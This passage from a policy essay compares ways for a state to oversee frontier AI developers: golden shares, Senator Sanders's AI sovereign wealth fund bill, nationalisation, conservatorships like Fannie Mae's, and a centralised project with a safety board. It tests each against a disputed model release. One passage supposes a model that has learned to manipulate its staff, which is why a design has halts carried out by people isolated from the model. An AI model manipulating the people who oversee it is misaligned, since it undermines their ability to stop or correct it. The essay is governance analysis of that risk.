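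Wide ownership may not solve the problem of harm to outsiders, even though the owners would also be among the potential victims. Bostrom expects shareholders' interests beyond profit to count for more at an AGI company than at other companies. In the worked example, suppose that the expected damage of $200 billion and the users' benefit of $30 billion are spread equally across the world's eight billion people. Early release then costs each person about $21, while shareholders receive a net gain of about 1% of the value of their shares.

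Only people who own more than about $2,100 of stock would therefore want to release rather than wait. Votes come with shares, so these larger investors would win easily. Under Bostrom's model, someone other than the shareholders must still insist on safety, and he assigns most of that responsibility to the host government.

However, the owners who protect the company from seizure could also resist a delay, because pension funds, foreign treasuries and politically connected investors would all have money at stake. The government could still legally block a model, but doing so would make it more enemies. Wide shareholding may reproduce the conflict between shareholder and regulator on a larger scale, with officials' friends and allies holding the shares instead of the state.

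Bostrom also warns that if AI improves very quickly, ordinary rule-making will not keep up, and much will depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or government representatives inside the company. He accepts that investors would need extra reassurance if the government became so closely involved.

His proposal is more persuasive as an alternative to an international race between state projects than as a way to make one company careful, because it does not specify what the safety rules should be.

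### What a golden share could do

A golden share gives the state a direct say without a financial reason to want a high share price. The deal that the government announced with US Steel in 2025 lets it veto some of the steelmaker's decisions. A golden share written to protect factories or prevent a foreign takeover would do nothing about an AI model. A clause for AI safety might read:

> The company needs the holder's written consent to start a training run above a stated size, to weaken a safeguard, or to continue training, use internally or release a model that its tests have not shown to be below every listed danger threshold. At least 45 days before acting, the company must give the holder all relevant test results and any objections from its safety staff. The holder's silence counts as refusal. Consent to internal use or release lapses after six months, or immediately after a serious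 incident.

The first sentence deals with inconclusive tests by requiring the company to show that a model is safe enough, instead of requiring the government to show that it is dangerous. The second provides the information that the Intel terms leave out. The government cannot use a veto to order a company to withdraw a product, so the third sentence makes the government's consent lapse, after which the company needs permission to keep the model on sale.

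A government veto over releases would resemble the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to stop a release. A government agency would have the advantage that none of its officials sit on the company's board. It might also have its own technical staff, as the federal centre that tests AI models does. But how well the veto worked would depend on the person using it.

If the president held the share personally, a company that needed consent for every major release could hardly refuse the president a favour, such as building a data centre in a swing state or changing how a model answers political questions. The White House might also approve a dangerous model early because the armed forces wanted it. The Intel papers describe officials using control over grants to obtain something else, which is a reason to take these risks seriously. Giving the share to an independent agency, and letting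 it refuse consent only because of the dangers on the list, would reduce them.

The clause would also bind only the company that issued the share, so rivals could take its customers while it waited. The government could ask every leading developer for the same share, but it would then be building a licensing system one contract at a time. The best argument for starting with a golden share is that a company can agree to one before lawmakers agree on a general rule.

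### The test case

The table shows each instrument operating alone. The small stake is a non-voting 5% in a separate fund, and the golden share contains the clause above.

| | Small stake | Golden share | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of the dispute? | Nobody at the fund | The holder, 45 days before release | Whoever the host country's law names |
| Who decides? | The chief executive | The chief executive, but only with consent | The chief executive, within the law |
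| Who can overrule a release? | The board | The board or the holder | The board or the host government |
| Who checks afterwards? | Nobody new; the fund might sue | The holder, when consent comes up for renewal | Regulators, if the law requires it |

With the small stake, the release goes ahead on schedule unless the board stops it, as it would at an ordinary company. The fund's managers learn of the dispute from the news, if at all. If the model later causes serious harm, they could try to sue the directors, but a lawsuit might reduce the value of the fund's shares.

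Under Bostrom's model, the outcome depends on the host government's rules. If the law forbids a release only when tests show that an AI model is dangerous, the company can go ahead, because these tests are inconclusive. A government representative inside the company might hear the safety staff's side and ask for a delay. The company would have to comply only if the law gave that representative, or someone the representative could reach in time, the power to require one.

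The golden share changes the result most. Managers need the holder's consent to release the model while the cyber tests remain inconclusive, so the safety staff get their two months if the holder does nothing. The holder cannot order a particular test but can say which results would secure its consent, which usually has much the same effect.

The harder problem is reviewing the holder's consent after a release. If an approved model caused damage, the holder would have to decide whether the evidence had justified approving it. Few people judge their own decisions harshly, so the clause would also need to send the test results to someone who had no part in the approval.

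## Half or full state ownership

A golden share lets the state block a release, but others still set the company's aims. Advocates of half or full public ownership want the state to help set those aims and to collect much of the profit.

### The case for public votes

Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI models get their abilities from shared knowledge. Developers trained them on billions of books, songs, videos and conversations, mostly without paying the people who made them. He concludes that the resulting wealth must benefit humanity, not just a few founders and investors. Kim adds in *AI’s power boom needs a public safeguard* that the public supported the industry through research funding, electricity infrastructure and tax incentives.

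Taken alone, this argument supports sharing the money, which a tax on profits could do. The argument for votes depends on risk. In the second section's worked example, an early release exposed people outside the company to an expected loss of $200 billion without giving them a say. A dividend might partly compensate them after an accident, but a vote could let them refuse the risk beforehand. Sanders wants both dividends and votes. According to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he thinks AI's future "must not be decided behind closed doors in Silicon Valley".

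### The Sanders bill

Sanders announced his plan in a Senate speech on 1 June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, and released the text on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass by early January, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it in the new, Democratic Congress.

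The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, enough to give the government half of each class of the company's shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to a public fund. Its existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

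The state would keep its half, because a company that issued more shares to investors or employees would have to give the fund an equal number free. That would make raising money expensive. If a developer worth $1 trillion, half of it in private hands, sold $100 billion of new stock, the company would be worth $1.1 trillion and the fund's half would be worth $550 billion. The fund would gain $50 billion at the expense of the older private owners. Owners facing that cost might raise less money and build large models more slowly. They might also borrow more, which would add to the debts that already give developers a reason to hurry.

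An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. The president would have to choose four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. Five seats would go to people who represent or know about labour, public investment funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own stock in the companies and could not work for them for five years after leaving.

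Sanders's bill directs the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not high returns. In the worked example, a state that held half the shares and voted only for returns still favoured release, whereas a commission that gave enough weight to public safety would wait. The bill also protects the fund's directors from lawsuits if they put these goals ahead of profit. But it does not rank the goals, so managers who wanted to release a model could justify it by citing competition or solvency.

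According to the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would use its shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people". The bill would require the commission to vote its shares and put as many people on each board as those shares allow, but it does not instruct the commission to block such decisions. Whether the commission could block a release would depend on company law.

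### What half the votes can do

With half the votes, the commission could block other shareholders' decisions but could not pass its own if every shareholder voted. However, some shareholders of a large listed company usually don't vote. In Delaware, most shareholder decisions need only a majority of the votes present at a meeting, and board candidates can normally win by getting the most votes. If the commission and private owners each held 100 shares, and the owners of only 80 private shares voted, the commission could outvote them and fill every board seat. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*, written before the bill's text came out, described "equal board representation", but the bill does not limit the commission to half the seats.

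A tie is more likely where founders hold much of the stock and every shareholder votes. A tied election fills no seats, so the sitting directors stay. The commission could not remove them by itself, because removal requires a majority of all the voting shares, including those whose owners don't vote.

A chief executive can usually release a model without the board's approval, so a release goes ahead if the directors split evenly on whether to stop it. The commission's directors would have a veto only if the company's rules required the board to approve each release. If the commission got such a rule adopted early, it would not need a majority in every later dispute. A Delaware court can appoint a custodian when a deadlocked board threatens the company with irreparable harm, but not when the deadlock threatens only the public.

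The bill also removes one of the best safety arguments for owning half of every developer. A common owner could tell all of them to delay their releases by two months, so that none lost customers to another. But the bill bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates how competing companies behave. This would prevent price-fixing, but it would also rule out coordinated delays, because companies compete over release dates too. The commission might be able to apply one published safety standard to each company separately, though a rival or an unhappy shareholder could challenge even that.

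### Anthropic's and OpenAI's special shares

Because the tax applies to every class of stock, the government would also receive half of the special shares that control Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, it would hold a second Class F share alongside the founders' and a second Class T share alongside the trust's. Class F as a whole carries 50.1% of the general votes, so the two holders would presumably split those votes.

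| Holder | General votes now | General votes after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, through Class F and Class A | About 61% | About 31% |
| Other Class A shareholders | About 39% | About 19% |
| Public fund | None | 50% |

The founders would lose their majority. They could force a tie only if every other private shareholder voted with them, so the commission could probably win the three board seats that the founders now control in practice.

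The Long-Term Benefit Trust would also lose power. The trust and the commission would each hold one Class T share, and neither could elect or remove Class T directors without the other. Trustees who wanted to replace a director after a reckless release would need the commission's consent. If the two agreed about safety, together they could choose at least six of the seven directors, and a cautious majority would be much more secure than it is now. If they disagreed, the sitting Class T directors would stay.

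The fund would also receive half of the Class E shares, which seem to let employees join the founders in overruling the trust. It is unclear how many votes the fund's half would carry, because Class E votes depend on pledges to charity and the fund would have made none.

At OpenAI, the fund would get as many Class N shares as the foundation holds, so neither could replace a director without the other. If they disagreed, the existing board would stay in office. The foundation's safety committee could still stop a release as long as its agreement with the company remained in force.

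A separate part of the bill could change both boards sooner. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to stop sharing directors or officers with any organisation that is not an AI company covered by the bill. Read literally, this would separate the boards of OpenAI and its foundation, as the foundation's critics want. It would also make Vas Narasimhan choose between running Novartis and staying on Anthropic's board, where he is one of the two members of the safety and risk committee.

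The bill also bars any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company. If that includes minority stakes, Microsoft would have 90 days to sell OpenAI shares worth perhaps $200 billion. Lawyers would have to settle whether the foundation, a charity that makes health grants, counts as a business. If it does, it would lose both its shares and its control of OpenAI.

### Full public ownership

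In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) argue that the government should take full ownership of the two companies, but only if investors no longer want them. They think the companies may never make lasting profits, because their models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give away models that are only a little worse. They want the government to take over in that case because many people would still miss the products if the companies collapsed.

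The proposal would split each company in two. Public managers would run research and product development as something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres as utilities, like water or electricity suppliers, under strict rules on prices. Executives would get no payout, and researchers would earn civil service pay. Public managers could also limit training according to its costs and benefits, instead of having two companies duplicate much of each other's work.

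This last point is the strongest safety argument for the plan, because a single public laboratory would have no domestic rival to race, which would remove much of the competitive pressure in the worked example. But Schneier and Sanders do not say which official would approve a release, and Congress is poorly suited to judging individual models.

Civil service pay might also drive away the safety researchers the laboratory would need most. Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave, but doubt that struggling private rivals could pay them much more. They could be right after a crash, at least within the US.

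Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far. In November, three months after the article appeared, they paid more than $80 billion for its shares. If a collapse came only after years of rapid progress, the state would have owned nothing while private owners had the most reason to hurry.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalize AI companies without waiting for a collapse. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a technology with the destructive power of a weapon is too dangerous for a few rich men to control. He cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that, on his reading, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He also notes that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they have to guess whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or meant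 to impress investors.

Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout, partly because France had paid owners large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replies that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act as leverage, a 1950 law that lets the president put military orders ahead of a company's other orders.

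The Defense Production Act is a weak tool for taking ownership. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Ackerman's newsletter Forever Wars, explains that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and that Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire the next year. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* treats the idea that the act can "nationalize" industry as part of a long-running political narrative. The Forever Wars essay concedes that outright nationalisation may be impossible under the act, and suggests forcing prices down until private ownership is worth little, then putting failing companies into receivership, which hands control to an outside manager.

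In the essay's scenario for running the laboratories, the armed forces operate the data centres and an investment office in the Pentagon gains great economic power. The essay acknowledges that it offers no full programme. This plan could replace shareholders' pressure for an early release with pressure from a customer. Early in 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the same act against Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Sam Altman, also quoted there, had thought about nationalisation but did not find it "super likely".

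### An owner that leaves management alone

Most governments that own companies do not run them day to day. The OECD's guidelines on the corporate governance of state-owned enterprises describe the standard design, in which the government publishes an ownership policy explaining why it owns the company and what it expects from it. An independent board sets the strategy, chooses the chief executive and supervises management, while ministers stay out of daily operations. Officials who manage the state's shares work separately from those who regulate the industry. Independent external auditors examine the accounts.

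The government could use its ownership policy for an AI developer to put safety ahead of returns and to set out what the board should do when tests are inconclusive. It would have to make these decisions in public, before it knew which model or election they might affect. This design also avoids a weakness in Ackerman's proposal, where the armed forces would both control the computers and want to use the models.

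Keeping ministers at a distance prevents them from ordering a reckless release, but also from ordering a delay. The design therefore needs a regulator with the power to stop a release. A financial audit would not show whether a cyber test was any good.

Sanders's commission follows only part of this design, in that its aims would be public and it would not regulate AI. But its directors would have to pursue the commission's goals even against the company's financial interests, while the OECD wants directors of state-owned companies to exercise independent judgement in the interests of the company as a whole. Sanders's choice is easier to defend on safety grounds, because a director loyal only to the company may ignore harm to everyone else.

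### Objections and replies

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Goble raises this objection to such plans in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*. Ackerman's proposal conflicts directly with the amendment. He responds in his newsletter that courts often defer to the government on national security, and that supporters could threaten to add judges to the Supreme Court.

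Sanders calls his measure an excise tax on AI activity, and Congress has broad powers to tax. A company could argue that a tax that takes half its votes and must be paid in shares is really a seizure. If the courts agreed, the government might owe owners about $7 trillion, Sanders's estimate of the fund's value. Schneier and Sanders largely avoid this problem by waiting until the shares are nearly worthless. A government that mainly wanted safety could take votes without any right to profits, which should cost much less.

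Another objection is that the president might control the commissioners. Under the bill, the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the heads of two other agencies in 2020 and 2021. Each of those agencies had a single head, so the rulings do not settle whether the protection is lawful for a commission of seven, but they make it less secure. If the courts struck it down, the president could direct half the votes at every large AI company.

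The lists offer some protection, but the leaders of the majority in each house would write them all. If one party held both houses and the presidency, its leaders would supply every name, and they could still choose friendly independents despite the limit of four members from one party. The bill doesn't stagger the first terms, so one president could replace all seven commissioners at about the same time. Letting minority leaders write some of the lists and staggering the terms would fix much of this.

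Annual payments could also give the commission a reason to favour speed. Sanders wants the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, more than $1,000 per American. Fortune (2026) reported that he expects the money to come from the companies' dividends. Since every shareholder of a given class gets the same dividend per share, a company would have to pay out 5% of its whole value to cover the fund's part. At Anthropic's end-of-November valuation, that would be $65 billion a year, nearly all of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

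The bill only authorises these payments, so Congress could pay less, and no payment could force the fund to sell shares. In the worked example, a single delay reduces the value of the fund's half by $10 billion, which would lower the annual payment by only about $1.50 per person. But a long pause that cut the value of all AI shares by 10% would cost each American about $100 a year, and voters would notice. Basing payments on the fund's average value over several years, rather than one, as the bill does, would spread out the loss.

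Internazionale's *L'impero statunitense colpisce ancora* (2026) makes a related objection from the left, that data centres can move abroad and use other people's land, water and power while Americans keep receiving the profits. Americans would also gain from US restrictions on Chinese chips that keep AI expensive elsewhere. This is awkward for Sanders, who bases his argument on knowledge that came from all of humanity but would pay only Americans. A fund that also paid people in other countries could answer the objection, but Congress would be less likely to vote for it.

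Other critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Under Sanders's bill, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still owe the tax if it kept its former owners, or if it kept most of its management and a large part of its business in the US. These rules would do less to stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

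### The test case

Suppose the developer in the test case is an ordinary listed company and the commission already owns half of it. The commission's directors learn of the dispute at the same time as the rest of the board. The bill gives the commissioners themselves no separate right to the test results.

The chief executive decides when to release the model, but a majority of the board can order the two-month delay. If the commission has used low turnout to fill most of the seats, it probably has that majority, and investors could not sue its directors for choosing safety over profit. If the board is evenly split, the company releases the model on schedule unless its rules require the board to approve the release.

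Afterwards, the commission has to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and report every year on the positions it took in boardrooms. The annual report may leave out confidential information, which would probably include the cyber tests. (The drafting is also muddled here, because the report is supposed to describe the work of commissioners who serve as directors, and another clause bars them from doing so.)

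A public laboratory like the one Schneier and Sanders describe would have no investors asking for an early release, so its manager could more easily agree to wait. Congress could overrule the manager by passing a law, but could rarely do so within two months. Officials in the agency overseeing the laboratory could act sooner, and they might push for release if they wanted the model for military use. Congress could call the manager to testify afterwards, but would need its own experts to judge the answers.

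Under the OECD's design, the board of a state-owned developer would decide without ministers' involvement. The safety staff would get their delay if the ownership policy treated an inconclusive test as a failed one. Otherwise, they would have to persuade the board or the regulator. The government would also have to hire someone besides the external auditor to check the cyber tests.

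## Government direction of privately run operations: conservatorships and contractor-run laboratories

A government can also take charge of a developer's most important decisions without buying the company or replacing its managers. In a conservatorship, a public agency takes over the powers of a company's shareholders and directors, while the managers usually keep running the company. In a contractor-run laboratory, the government owns the site and pays a private or non-profit contractor to operate it under a performance contract.

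### The case for leaving managers in place

The holder of a golden share can stop a release but cannot order a company to run another month of tests or take a model off the market. A conservator can do all three without a board vote. A government that hires a contractor can write its aims and limits into the contract and look for another contractor if the first ignores them.

When the government directs a privately run developer, the people who know how to train and test AI models stay in their jobs on private-sector pay. The public laboratory that Schneier and Sanders proposed would have paid civil service salaries and might have lost these staff.

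If the companies stay private, the government also avoids paying compensation or fighting in court, as it would in a full takeover. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that the government would want willing partners and that companies will be willing only if they can profit.

### The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The main American example is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against losses. At the end of 2025, Fannie Mae alone owned or guaranteed an estimated 24% of the country's single-family mortgage debt, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Both companies had private stockholders and suffered severe losses when the housing market collapsed. On 6 September 2008, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), placed them in conservatorship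 with their boards' consent, according to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*.

The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, lists twelve grounds for a takeover. Most are financial, such as owing more than the company owns or having too little capital. A few concern conduct, such as wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order or hiding records from the agency's examiners. The company's consent is also enough. A company that objects has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the conservator. Directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders or creditors for doing so.

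The agency immediately acquires every power of the company's shareholders, directors and officers, and may then let them exercise some of those powers on its behalf. Fannie Mae's shareholders still have their shares, but its directors now owe duties only to FHFA, not to the shareholders or the company.

### The decisions the agency kept

FHFA handed most daily business back. In 2008 it reconstituted both boards and told them to follow normal corporate governance practices, according to an archived page, FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae Freddie Conservatorships*. It also sent each board a letter of instruction explaining which decisions needed its consent. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2015) gives examples from the 2012 letters:

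- executive pay and annual operating budgets
- legal settlements above $50 million
- material changes to contracts with the five largest sellers and servicers of single-family mortgages (servicers collect borrowers' payments)
- anything likely to damage the company's reputation significantly or bring substantial bad publicity

A contract covers only what its drafters anticipated, a weakness that Hart and colleagues identified in their analysis of private prisons. A conservator can fill such gaps later. For example, the letters did not specifically mention sales of the right to service mortgages, but FHFA told the companies to submit certain sales for approval. FHFA had an owner's power to decide whatever the documents left open, without having bought the companies.

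FHFA sets short-term goals through a yearly scorecard. Each goal has a weight, and part of senior executives' pay depends on the company's score. In 2013, a goal that included keeping mortgage credit available counted for 20% of the total. By 2015, under a new director, the corresponding goal counted for 40%. An AI conservator could use a scorecard to give careful testing more weight than sales, but the next conservator could reverse the weights within a year.

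### What the agency missed

FHFA staff attended the companies' board meetings and weekly management meetings, and the agency's director told Congress in January 2015 that it was involved in "virtually every decision" the companies made.

The agency's inspector general, who audits it and reports to Congress, was more critical, finding that FHFA had at times failed to test the companies' decisions independently or to make sure that they carried out its orders. The companies lost an estimated $158 million by reimbursing servicers for overpriced insurance, and wrongly paid servicers another $159 million. Under the first letters of instruction, the two companies had reached different conclusions about which decisions needed consent.

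These losses were small relative to the companies' multi-trillion-dollar business, but the same kinds of mistake could do more damage at an AI developer. For instance, managers might decide that offering a model to fifty selected customers did not count as a release and so needed no approval.

Workload may be part of the problem. In 2014, FHFA completed more than 750 actions as conservator, about three every working day. The division that coordinated them had 25 posts, seven of them vacant when the inspector general reported, though other parts of the agency helped. A similarly stretched conservator of an AI developer could easily approve a release without examining the tests behind it.

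Since March 2025, FHFA's director has chaired Fannie Mae's board and FHFA's general counsel has sat on it. They probably learn of problems sooner as a result. But the director now leads both the board and the agency that is the company's regulator and conservator, so any independent check has to come from elsewhere.

Courts have little power to check the conservator. The statute forbids them to "restrain or affect" the agency's use of its powers as conservator, and the Department of Justice (2020) cited this clause to the Supreme Court when shareholders challenged an agreement to send the companies' profits to the Treasury. In 2021 the Court held that the clause barred the challenge because FHFA had acted within its powers. Courts can still intervene if a conservator exceeds its powers.

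No other federal or state agency may direct the conservator either. But the Supreme Court also ruled in the same case that the president can dismiss FHFA's director at will, so in practice the president is best placed to overrule the conservator.

### Why a temporary measure has lasted

FHFA's director said in the conservatorship's seventh year that it "cannot and should not be a permanent state". Fannie Mae was still in conservatorship in spring 2026, after more than 17 years.

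Congress never agreed on a replacement. None of the reform plans came close to passing, according to the Furman Center's *When Will Government Control of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae End?*. Meanwhile, the government found the companies useful. The Obama administration talked of winding them down but routinely asked them to do more, such as helping distressed families keep their homes.

The financial terms also made it hard for the companies to leave conservatorship. By the end of 2014, the Treasury had put in $187.5 billion to keep them solvent. A 2012 amendment required them to pay the Treasury nearly all their profits every quarter. They had paid $292 billion in dividends by May 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2019), but these payments kept them from saving enough to buy back the Treasury's shares. FHFA had also promised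 not to end the conservatorships without the Treasury's written approval, so the department that received the dividends could prolong them.

Fannie Mae has since been building capital. Its net worth reached $112.7 billion at the end of March 2026, and the Trump administration has considered a stock offering, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae g-fee gains outweighed by loss provisions, valuations*.

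A government running a leading AI developer could find it even harder to give up control, because it might come to depend on the company's models for defence as well as revenue. A law creating AI conservatorships could make each one expire after, say, two years unless Congress voted to extend it. If Congress could not agree, the conservatorship would then end instead of continuing.

### A safety board that can look but not order

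The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency, oversees the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the law requires all members to be respected experts in nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the department must give the board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

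Unlike part-time directors and trustees, a board like this would not have to depend on managers for information about a contractor-run AI laboratory, because it could send experts to look at the tests. Its members would also have no production schedule to meet, so a delay would not hurt them.

But a department that wanted the model quickly could reply to the recommendation and proceed without following it. The duty to respond means officials can't later claim nobody warned them. That may deter them from ignoring a warning if outsiders can read the exchange, but much of the work at an AI laboratory with military uses would probably be secret.

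### A centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse would give a safety board for AI much more power. She considers what safeguards the US government would need if it brought the development of artificial general intelligence into a single project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should.

In her design, Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or forbid major steps. The board members have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. The technical team has to present a safety case before the project starts training a large model, moves on to the later stages of training, uses the model internally or connects it to new systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The project can go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agrees.

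As under the golden share clause, doubt therefore leads to delay. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely.

Any member of the technical staff could also immediately halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The halt would be carried out by a designated colleague who had no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. A saboteur could abuse this power, but the short time limit would reduce the damage. The president could also order a halt.

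Technical teams would report dangerous capabilities to the board, internal auditors and a separate team whose only job was to estimate risk. An employee who disagreed with a decision could take the matter to an expert panel, anonymously if necessary, through a representative.

That last protection would matter for contractors' employees. Existing federal law protects them if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Someone worried about an inconclusive cyber test might struggle to meet that standard, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests lawmakers consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

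### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. His closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the American company Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries share the costs. (He notes that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.)

The partners would begin with a pilot project, buying chips together and training one advanced model. Every year or two, they would decide whether to pay for a larger one. If the project went well, the most advanced chips would go to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to it alone. Private developers could then join it or work on smaller models.

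Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions after consulting the allies and companies. They could not outvote Washington but could threaten to leave, which would give them some influence because allies make much of the equipment needed for advanced chips. Belfield also thinks that having to explain a plan to several governments would make a reckless decision less likely.

| | Government | Operators | Inspectors |
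|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | FHFA sets goals, keeps listed decisions and can intervene in any other | Boards and managers run daily business | An inspector general audits FHFA |
| Centralised project | Congress empowers the board; the president can halt training | Technical teams build models, make safety cases and can stop training | Internal auditors check procedures; a separate team estimates risk |
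| Allied partnership | Washington decides; allies pay, advise and can leave | Companies supply chips, run data centres and train models | An international AI agency could oversee the partnership and the organisations licensed to use its models |

Belfield compares his partnership with private development and with a purely national project. He ranks the partnership first for safety and four other qualities, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

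Both designs would reduce commercial competition at home but might increase competition between countries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a US national project would lower the risk of misuse compared with lightly regulated private development. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI as equally high under either approach, and the risk of war as higher under the national project. They accept that central control makes safeguards easier to apply, but fear an arms race.

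Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that if tests were inconclusive, fear of being overtaken by adversaries might lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. Belfield answers that a partnership combining American and allied chips and talent would have a clear lead and could wait without being overtaken. That depends on the size of the lead. If it were six to twelve months, as Amodei's estimate of the gap with China suggests, a two-month delay would use up a sixth to a third of it.

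### What does not carry over to AI

The government has no equivalent legal grounds for placing an AI developer in conservatorship. FHFA's statute covers housing finance companies, and most of its grounds would not apply to a developer that is dangerous but solvent and highly profitable. The grounds about defying an order or hiding records would fit an AI developer better, but they require a regulator that can already issue orders and inspect records. Congress would have to create that regulator before conservatorship could serve as the regulator's last resort.

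Congress would also have to require an AI conservator to put public safety first. FHFA's job is instead to make the companies sound and preserve their assets. In the second section's worked example, a conservator with that job would have approved the early release, just as the owners did.

An AI developer's conservator might also lose the people who understand its models. It would still have the models if they resigned, just as a mortgage company keeps its mortgages when employees leave, but it would lack their expertise. In 2023, OpenAI's employees showed that nearly all of a company's staff can threaten to leave at short notice.

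Government security rules could drive away more of the skilled private staff. Belfield writes that employees at many government facilities must be citizens, give up their personal devices at the door and work in cramped, windowless rooms. Vetting can cover their finances, drug use and sexual preferences. He expects rules like these to hurt recruitment and slow research, which weakens the claim that government direction keeps those staff in place.

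For a contractor-run laboratory, the hardest task would be defining safe performance. Suppose a contractor earns a $10 million bonus for finishing a model on schedule and loses $30 million if inspectors later find that it skipped a test it should have run. If inspectors catch one skipped test in five, the expected penalty is only $6 million, so skipping a test to meet the deadline is profitable. It remains profitable unless inspectors catch more than one in three. The government could raise the penalty, but a contractor could fairly object to losing more money over a test that nobody had told it to run.

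Better inspectors would help more than a longer contract, but they may be hard to find. Nuclear safety is an established profession, whereas experts on AI disagree about the main dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. She would recruit board members with specific knowledge of those risks, for instance from the federal centre that tests AI models or from independent groups such as METR.

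### The test case

Suppose first that the developer is already in a conservatorship like Fannie Mae's. Agency staff attend the weekly management meetings, so they will probably hear about the dispute if anyone raises it there. Managers decide on the release unless the letters of instruction reserve that decision for the agency. Even letters that don't mention AI models might cover the release, since releasing a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks might well bring bad publicity.

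The conservator can order the two-month delay with a single instruction, and neither the shareholders nor the board can block it. They also could not stop the conservator from releasing the model if the board wanted to wait. The president could dismiss the conservator, but might be the one asking for the model. An inspector general could investigate afterwards, though the office would need specialists to repeat the cyber tests.

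At a contractor-run laboratory with an advisory safety board, the board's inspectors could read test results and talk to safety staff before a release. They could recommend a delay, but the department in charge would decide whether to accept it. If the rules let officials reply after the release date, the recommendation might have no effect. The board could later examine whether its warning had been correct.

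In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, the safety staff would have the advantage. The technical team could not make a convincing safety case from inconclusive tests, and a minority of the board could block it from proceeding, with two votes being enough on a five-member board with a two-thirds rule. Her examples of decisions that need approval include connecting a model to new systems, which a public release would probably involve, though they do not include release itself. The president could stop the project's training runs but would have no formal power to override the board's refusal. Internal auditors would then check whether everyone had followed the procedure.

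Under the allied partnership, the outcome would depend on the US government. Belfield wants rigorous testing before, during and after training, but does not say which official would approve a release or what should happen when tests are inconclusive. Allies who heard about the dispute could argue for the delay. Leaving the partnership would take them more than two months, so they would have to convince the US government that they might refuse to pay for the next model.

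## Regulating developers instead of owning them

Before Congress could put an AI developer in conservatorship, it would have to create a regulator that could give developers orders. Many people think Congress should stop there and have the state set and enforce rules for all developers without taking over their shares or boards. They disagree mainly about whether the rules should let the state stop a model.

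### The case against a government stake

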